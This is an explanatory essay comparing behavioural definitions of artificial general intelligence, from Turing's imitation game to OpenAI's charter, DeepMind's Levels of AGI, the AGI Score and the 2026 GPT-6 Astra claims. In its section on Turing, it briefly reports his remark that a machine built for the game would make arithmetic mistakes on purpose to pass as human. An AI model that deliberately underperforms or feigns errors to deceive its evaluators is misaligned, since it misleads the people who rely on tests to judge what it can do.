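# Behavioural definitions of artificial general intelligence: the main critiques and the case for dropping AGI as the goal of AI research

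## What AGI means and what makes a definition behavioural

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad ability, as opposed to one that does a single thing well, such as playing chess. Most people who use the term take human ability as the standard, but they agree on little else. Many of the best-known definitions are behavioural, in which a system counts as AGI if it performs well enough on a wide enough range of tasks, regardless of how it works internally. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, or was about to, with its model Astra. Musser pointed out the same month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions. By others, today's systems still lack essential faculties.

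### From Turing's game to company charters

The behavioural approach is older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" He argued that settling it by how people ordinarily use the words would make it a matter for an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with the machine as with the man. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the machine has to pass for a human being.

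Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast, though it is easy to mistake for a pass mark. The test can support a claim that a machine thinks but can't refute one, since, as Turing granted, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be hopeless at passing for a person. The game also rewards resemblance to a person over ability. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness takes 30 seconds over an addition and gets it wrong by 100, and Turing remarks elsewhere that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.

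The words "artificial general intelligence" first turn up, as far as anyone knows, in a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing could set off an arms race too fast to control. He had in mind systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation where a human mind would otherwise be necessary. They did not have to copy the brain or be "conscious". What mattered to Gubrud was replacement: machines that could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle would give a state a war machine that never tired and never refused. (The words "industrial or military" have dropped out of the version that Google DeepMind's Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward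 AGI*, quote.)

The term became popular through a separate coinage. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they needed a better title than "Real AI". Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for ideas and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The term "strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that other AI was weak, and philosophers used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel liked the echo of "g", the general factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also saw problems with the new term, writing that no real system will ever be totally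 general and that, as for intelligence, "nobody has a totally clear idea what it means".

The people who adopted the name AGI were outsiders. Goertzel told Musser that during the slump in AI research in the 1990s, anyone who talked of building thinking machines was seen as "a nutcase". AGI's supporters objected to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one job. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, gave two examples from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but adapting its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have required heavy re-engineering, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person each time they changed tasks.

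They borrowed their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field. In 2005 Nilsson had proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", in a passage that the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. His sample list includes paralegal, financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. He answered colleagues who might find this too hard by pointing out that humans do all of these jobs. In the abstract that Adams and colleagues quote, however, Nilsson wanted systems with fairly few built-in abilities that could learn any of the jobs, rather than a separate program for each. A large enough collection of special-purpose programs would pass his test as worded without being the kind of system he wanted.

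Companies then took over the term. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI has to be highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles the employment test, but raises the standard from "acceptably" to "outperform". Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, and he co-wrote both of the Google DeepMind papers that try to make AGI measurable: the one by Burnell and colleagues and an earlier one by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

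### Doing, learning and inner workings

Definitions of AGI differ in the criteria they use. The OpenAI charter defines AGI by what a system does. Learning-based definitions are concerned with how efficiently a system acquires new skills. François Chollet's is the best known, and Murray Shanahan's, which Morris and colleagues quote, requires an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Other definitions depend on a system's internal properties, such as whether it understands, is conscious or works anything like a brain. Someone who holds this kind of definition can accept that a machine passes every test ever devised and still consider it a simulation of intelligence.

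Suppose two systems get the same mark on a law exam, one after training on every past paper and the other after training on a single textbook. They are equal if we judge intelligence by what a system can do, but the second is far ahead if we judge it by how well a system learns. If intelligence requires understanding or consciousness, we can't compare the two from their marks alone.

The distinction between doing and learning is less sharp than this suggests, because learning also shows in behaviour and examiners test both by setting tasks. A test of doing scores the level a system has reached, while a test of learning scores how quickly it got there and how little it had to work from. Many definitions also mix criteria. Morris and colleagues count learning new tasks among the things an AGI must be able to do, and Burnell and colleagues include learning among the ten mental faculties they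 propose to test. Gubrud's definition included both the brain's complexity and factory work.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also sort definitions by whether they require a system to do tasks or to learn them, and then by scope. The scope may be everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They mention inner experience as another possible criterion but set it aside, arguing that engineers have no test that could show a system lacks it.

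### Why researchers wanted behaviour to decide

Turing had already answered the objection that thinking requires inner experience. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same goes for other people. In practice, people don't apply this standard to each other. To find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote, examiners ask questions and listen to the answers. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but he thought we could decide whether machines think without solving that mystery first.

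The later argument is more practical. Morris and colleagues argue that nobody can apply a definition that requires consciousness, because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. They also think that what a system can do matters more for judging its effects on the world. Gubrud's case illustrates this, since an army facing automated weapons factories has little reason to care whether the factories feel anything. A behavioural definition also leaves engineers free to choose how to build the system. Morris and colleagues do not rule out adding process to a definition later, since research into the internal mechanisms of models may one day provide usable measures of it.

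A definition can be testable in principle even if no adequate test exists yet. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition based on performance requires ever more benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method), while learning has a natural measure, the speed of adapting to a new task. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because someone still has to choose the new tasks. But the objection to performance has force, and Burnell and colleagues partly concede it. They find existing benchmarks too patchy for the purpose, with large gaps in attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good ones are public, so a system may have seen the answers in training.

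### The parts of a behavioural definition

A behavioural definition has five parts, though few authors spell out all of them. It needs a range of tasks, a group of people whose performance sets the standard, and a scoring rule that turns many results into one verdict. It also needs test conditions, such as how much time the system gets and which tools it may use, and some basis for calling the performance "intelligence". The two older proposals specify these parts to different degrees.

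| Part | Turing's imitation game | Nilsson's employment test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Any question an interrogator can type | The jobs people do for pay, manual work included |
| Comparison group | A man playing the same part | People who hold those jobs |
| Scoring rule | How often the interrogator guesses wrong, against the rate with a human player | Fraction of jobs done acceptably |
| Test conditions | Typed messages only; five minutes in Turing's forecast | Open |
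| Step to "intelligence" | Turing drops the original question as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" | Human-level AI simply means doing what humans do |

A common short definition of AGI today is a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given nearly this definition. It leaves most of the table blank, though it sounds definite.

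"Cognitive" excludes roofing and dishwashing, so the formula already differs from Nilsson's. But it doesn't settle whether tasks that are both mental and physical count. For example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen as one of five tests for AGI, which takes planning and improvisation but also manual work. Tasks also have no natural units. Legal work could be one task or four hundred, and until someone decides how to count, there is no total against which to measure "almost any".

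A definition that compares machines with "a human" also has to specify which humans. Most people cannot translate from Hungarian at all, so a mediocre translation program does better than the typical adult but worse than working translators. Burnell and colleagues would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues would compare them, skill by skill, only with adults who have the skill. The same behaviour could therefore pass under one rule and fail under the other.

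The word "almost" implies a scoring rule without stating it. Suppose there are ten tasks, each marked from 0 to 1, and a system gets full marks on nine and nothing on the tenth. Its average is (9 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.9. If the pass mark is an average of 0.8, the system is an AGI. If it must score at least 0.8 on every task, it fails, and this stricter rule may be the sensible one if the missing ability is something like remembering what happened yesterday. Weighting the tasks unequally could also change the result.

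The formula doesn't specify test conditions, such as whether the system may search the web, run programs or call on other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, which is awkward because we wouldn't say that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They also want the human participants to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions and access to tools.

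If a system passes an agreed behavioural test for AGI, people can interpret the result in two ways. They can take "AGI" to mean only that the system passed, which implies nothing about tasks outside the test. Or they can treat the pass as evidence of an underlying ability that will carry over to new tasks. This second claim is much stronger, and it requires the test to have construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. People usually want to make the stronger claim, because few people care about the test results for their own sake.

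### Badly defined, a bad goal, or far off

Critics of AGI make at least three claims, often together: that the term is badly defined, that AGI is a bad goal for researchers, and that it is a long way off. A person can accept any one of these without accepting the others.

The claim about aims usually comes with the phrase "north-star goal", meaning a single distant aim that guides a whole research field. Morris and colleagues use it approvingly, and write that human-level intelligence has played this role for many researchers since the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should pursue many specific goals instead. They deliberately do not define AGI, because its contested meaning is part of their subject, and their case does not depend on how near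 AGI is.

Goertzel has criticised both "general" and "intelligence" but has still pursued AGI for decades. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the existing definitions and the goal, but they still want systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived with the large language models of the day, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the AGI movement, criticises how today's models learn rather than the goal of AGI. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should need far less text and computing power than they do.

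The claims support one another in places. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that because the term is vague, researchers who use it differently can appear to agree on a goal they have never discussed. A precise definition would resolve that objection but not others. OpenAI's charter is clearer than most, but they still object to it because they see no good scientific or social reason for economic value to determine the purpose of AI research.

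## How four leading definitions turn performance into a verdict

No one can use a behavioural definition to reach a verdict until all its parts are specified. Four well-known proposals specify them in very different amounts of detail: a mathematical formula from 2007, a phrase in OpenAI's charter, a grid of levels from Google DeepMind, and a marking scheme based on the psychology of human abilities. Shane Legg contributed to both the formula and the grid.

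### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any machine. They started from an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and defined each part mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a maze. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but an agent that keeps count will notice a bias and change its guess. The agent learns its goal from the reward, much as a dog learns from treats. Legg and Hutter could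 have built a goal into the agent, but then each agent would only ever have one, and explaining the goal in words would require an agent that understands language.

The next problem is how to add up rewards over time. Suppose a hasty agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while a patient one averages 0.2 for 80 cycles of exploring and earns 1.0 from then on. After 100 cycles the patient agent has 36 points and the hasty one about 90. After 1,000 cycles the patient agent is ahead, by about 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone has to choose that rate, and the choice limits how far ahead planning is worthwhile. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment sets its own balance of early and late rewards.

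The full measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Environments with an element of chance count, as long as a program can work out the probabilities.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
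- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The measure needs weights because E is infinite, so the environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and an agent that prefers simple explanations will likewise do better under this measure.

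To see how strong the effect is, suppose three environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, giving them weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets full reward in the 10-bit environment and none elsewhere scores about 0.001. A beginner that gets half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and none in the complex one scores 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.078, 80 times as much. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations. The program gets a little reward in almost every environment, while Deep Blue gets none outside chess.

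The formula has no human comparison group. Legg told the magazine *The World of Intelligence* (2005) that he and Hutter were not defining intelligence in the human sense, and that human intelligence was a special case of something wider. The formula also sets no pass mark and hardly any test conditions. It counts cycles, not seconds, so an agent that took a century over each move would score the same as one that replied at once. It does reflect learning, because the agent has to work out the rules of its environment from the rewards.

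Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can compute K, the length of the shortest program that produces the description of the environment. If we find a 500-bit program that works, we know that K is at most 500. To show that K is exactly 500, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition and accept that K can only be approximated.

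The length of a program also depends on the programming language, which they call the "reference machine". They reply that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But because the weights are powers of two, a shift of only ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, which is enough to change which of two agents scores higher.

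### OpenAI's charter

According to OpenAI's charter, AGI would consist of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter has no list of tasks, no threshold and no test, so anyone applying the definition must decide what nearly every word means.

"Most" could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or money. In an economy of eight shop assistants who earn 20,000 a year and two lawyers who earn 200,000, a system that outperformed only the lawyers would cover a fifth of the jobs but 71% of the pay. "Outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper, and a system that drafted slightly worse contracts at a hundredth of the price would outperform humans on price but not on quality. "Humans" could mean average workers, the best in each trade, or whole firms. The plural "systems" seems to allow a large collection of specialised programs, which Nilsson had hoped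 to exclude from his employment test.

"Economically valuable" is also an awkward criterion because automation changes prices. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy, so a system could keep all its skills and still cover a shrinking share of valuable work. Fixing the list of jobs as of some date would solve this, but OpenAI's charter doesn't give one. It is unclear whether manual work counts. The wording includes it, since people are paid for manual work, but Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and infer that the company did not mean to include it.

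OpenAI and its leaders have worded the definition differently over time. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever, two of the company's founders, wrote "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous systems". This sets a lower bar, because an automated program can still need a person to direct each step. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work or value. In April 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive, restated the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. His *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five commitments but did not define AGI.

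Morris and colleagues see merit in the charter's definition because it doesn't depend on how a system works and because economic value at least suggests a yardstick. Their main complaint is that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They also object that a system creates value only once it is in use. If the law barred a machine from a job it could do, then on a strict reading its ability would not count. This second objection is weaker, because "outperform" can also refer to a trial in which the machine and a worker do the same job and nobody sells the result.

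OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra did not supply the missing test. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the company reported no result on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and instead highlighted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisation behind the benchmark recorded 99.9% when it used OpenAI's software to connect the model to the puzzles, but 62.7% when it used its own.

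### Levels of AGI

The Google DeepMind paper replaces the single finishing line with a scale. Morris and colleagues went through nine earlier definitions, the charter among them, and drew six principles from them. A definition of AGI should:

1. concern what a system can do, not how it does it;
2. cover both breadth and level of skill;
3. include mental tasks, such as learning and knowing when to ask for help, but not require physical ones;
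4. ask whether a system could do the work, not whether anyone has deployed it;
5. rely on tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to mark automatically;
6. describe stages on the way to AGI instead of one endpoint.

The grid comes from the second and sixth principles. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Its examples date from 2023 and early 2024.

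| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online piecework done by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
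| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Several rival definitions fit on the scale. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived at level 1, most of the older definitions at level 2, and the charter's standard at level 4. The scale has an advantage over a yes-or-no term because two people who disagree about whether a model "is AGI" may still agree about its level.

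The definition compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. The system must reach the standard on "most" cognitive tasks, which makes the definition much looser than its percentiles suggest. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten, at the 60th on three, and at the 20th on one. If "most" means more than half, it is a Virtuoso AGI. If "most" means nine tenths, it is only Competent, and if it means every task, the system isn't even that. Morris and colleagues leave the required share open. In one place they would accept a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark, and a few lines later they expect the share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too.

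They also decided not to propose a benchmark. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so they want a "living" benchmark with an agreed way of adding new tasks. It is easier to show that a system falls short, since that only requires finding some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, and suggest that this should depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, it makes sense to compare it with a driver using modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

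Performance in a test can also differ from performance in use. "Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but suggests that it may only be Competent in practice because most users struggle to write prompts that produce its best images.

Breadth is classed only as narrow or general, which is far less detail than the six rows for performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also grades the generality of AI agents into levels.

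Google DeepMind returned to the subject in a 2026 paper by Burnell and colleagues, which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, an evaluator would give the same tasks to the system, which had not seen them before, and to a large sample of people, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score.

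This is stricter than the 2023 paper in one respect. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system which lags behind humans in even one of the ten faculties does not match the generality of human intelligence, however strong it is in the others. But they don't name a profile that would count as AGI. Even if a system scored at the 99th percentile on all ten, matching almost anyone in the sample, they would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

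They are also more careful about measurement problems. The tasks may be poor or may fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to test, and a model may give wildly different answers to the same question on different runs. Tools make isolation harder, because a test of memory for historical events that allows web search only measures how well the system searches. They would report speed separately, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours. So far this is a plan, and they have plotted profiles only for three hypothetical systems.

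### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives real systems numerical scores. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

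Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each of them 10% of the total. These are their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
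| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
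| Speed | Copy text for 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adapting. In memory retrieval, it got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts.

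Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the test, not merely someone with a degree. A tone-deaf professor would presumably lose the point for musical judgement and so fall short of the standard for AGI. Burnell and colleagues list this definition among efforts that they think lack robust comparisons with human performance.

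GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, which sets the thinking time automatically. Unlike Burnell and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of tools, and regard web search and very long inputs as workarounds that can hide a missing memory. They describe tasks and give examples rather than setting fixed questions, and they invite people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition from companies that train their models on a known test, and graders can rephrase questions as a further check. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may reach different scores for the same model.

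They also separate AGI from economic success, on the grounds that a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now outdated. No official AGI Score exists for GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model, so nobody can use the published figures to check the claims that OpenAI and Nvidia executives made that September.

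### Rescoring GPT-5

The GPT-5 column adds up to 57 points out of 100, but the same behaviour gets a different score if the abilities are weighted differently. GPT-5 has 0 points for storing long-term memories. Someone who thinks that this is a job for a database and shouldn't count would give GPT-5 57 points out of 90, or about 63%. Someone who thinks it matters twice as much as any other ability would give it 57 out of 110, or about 52%. If a mind is only as good as its weakest ability, the score is 0.

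Hendrycks and colleagues have some sympathy with the "weakest ability" view. They compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They concede that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading". They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

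Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the average. The argument is that adding up scores treats abilities as interchangeable, when in people a poor working memory holds back reasoning as well. Fourati uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. The result is the geometric mean at p = 0 (as a limit) and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati calculates that GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average (a point more than the published total), 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from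 −1 to 1, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

The objection to simple addition is sound, but these replacement figures depend just as much on somebody's choices. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth. With the published scores, that floor gives GPT-5 about 15%, while a floor of one thousandth would give about 31%. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would also raise GPT-5's score from 24% to roughly 45%.

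Fourati also tries raising memory storage from 0 to 30% and finds that the new measure improves substantially. On the published scores, this change would raise the ordinary average only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean from about 15% to 54%. Most of that increase comes from lifting the memory score off the artificial floor. To support the measure, Fourati notes that 24% is close to the 18% that a stronger version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance.

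The choice of averaging rule changes how far away AGI seems and how fast it seems to be approaching, but not what counts as reaching it. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, and a system can average 100% only if it has full marks on every ability. The weakest-ability rule and all of Fourati's means give 100% in exactly the same case. Dropping an ability from the list does change what counts as AGI. If long-term memory were dropped, for example, a system without it could qualify.

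### What each definition leaves to judgement

Legg and Hutter's definition settles the most about what intelligence is but leaves the most to decide about how to test it. A tester would have to choose a reference machine, a way of approximating K and a manageable sample of environments. To test for AGI, they would also need to choose a pass mark, since the formula only ranks agents. But they could make and publish all these choices before testing any system.

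Readers of OpenAI's charter have to decide which work counts, whose performance a system must beat, how to measure that performance, and what share of the work the system must do better. The charter doesn't require them to decide before they see what a system can do. OpenAI could therefore look at what its newest model does well and choose a reading under which it counts as AGI, while a critic could look at what the model does badly and choose a reading under which it doesn't.

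Levels of AGI fixes the percentiles but not the list of tasks or the meaning of "most". Morris and colleagues want people from many organisations and disciplines to settle both. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, so some of the judging would always come after a model's results were known. This would make it harder for companies to train for the test, but testers could also more easily raise the standard whenever a system gets close. Burnell and colleagues have chosen the faculties and the human sample, but not yet the individual tasks or the profile that would count as AGI.

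The AGI Score has fixed weights and a fixed pass mark, but graders use their own judgement to mark the answers. For instance, a grader has to decide whether a model's retelling of a film it was shown last week is good enough to earn the point.

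## Why one system passes some definitions and fails others

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, executives at two companies had said that AGI was here, without defining it or naming a test. Other people then compared Astra with definitions and tests they chose themselves, and reached different verdicts.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one, but he was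 not sure which. He said AGI had become "almost this blurry thing", although he and his colleagues had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when he discussed memory. The interviewer suggested that a real AGI would keep learning after its training, whereas current models write notes to themselves and read them back. Brockman replied that whether memory is inside the model or on a scratchpad is a detail, so long as the system learns from you and adapts to your needs. On this behavioural view, a model that keeps good notes should get some of the AGI Score's points for storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 got none.

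Brockman hadn't said what he meant by AGI, so reporters looked for OpenAI's definition and found different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the charter's "most economically valuable work". Fortune (2026) recalled a definition that covered *all* economically valuable work, a much higher bar. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gave "generally smarter than humans". Someone who read only one of these articles could have thought the claim was clear, a small example of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the "illusion of consensus".

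Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Free Press Journal, he supported the claim by citing four years of progress in OpenAI's models, the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems behind Astra, and 400,000 more Nvidia chips to come. (He had deleted an earlier post that put the number of systems behind Astra at 300,000, as Roytburg noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).) We can infer from the number of chips how much OpenAI spent on training, but very little about what the model can do.

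Huang had used a test once before, one proposed by the podcaster Lex Fridman. In March Fridman asked him about an AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and Fortune reported Huang's answer that AGI had already been achieved. On an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, Huang called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026). It is strange to speak of AGI for certain tasks, since people coined the term to exclude systems that are only good at certain tasks.

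Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman more charitably, taking "AGI era" as a historical claim, like saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked most of what phones do now. That may well be what Brockman meant. But then no test result from September 2026 could show him to be right or wrong, and we would have to wait to see what people say later. Bauschard himself called Astra "Proto-AGI".

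### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Some of the proposed tests need a robot. In the coffee test, for example, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says this test is often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

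| Test | What the system must do | Evidence on Astra, early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a human in typed conversation | Only results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | Only results from earlier GPT models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels |
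| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate work tasks | 41.4% |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a strange kitchen | None; Astra's published results are for work on a screen |

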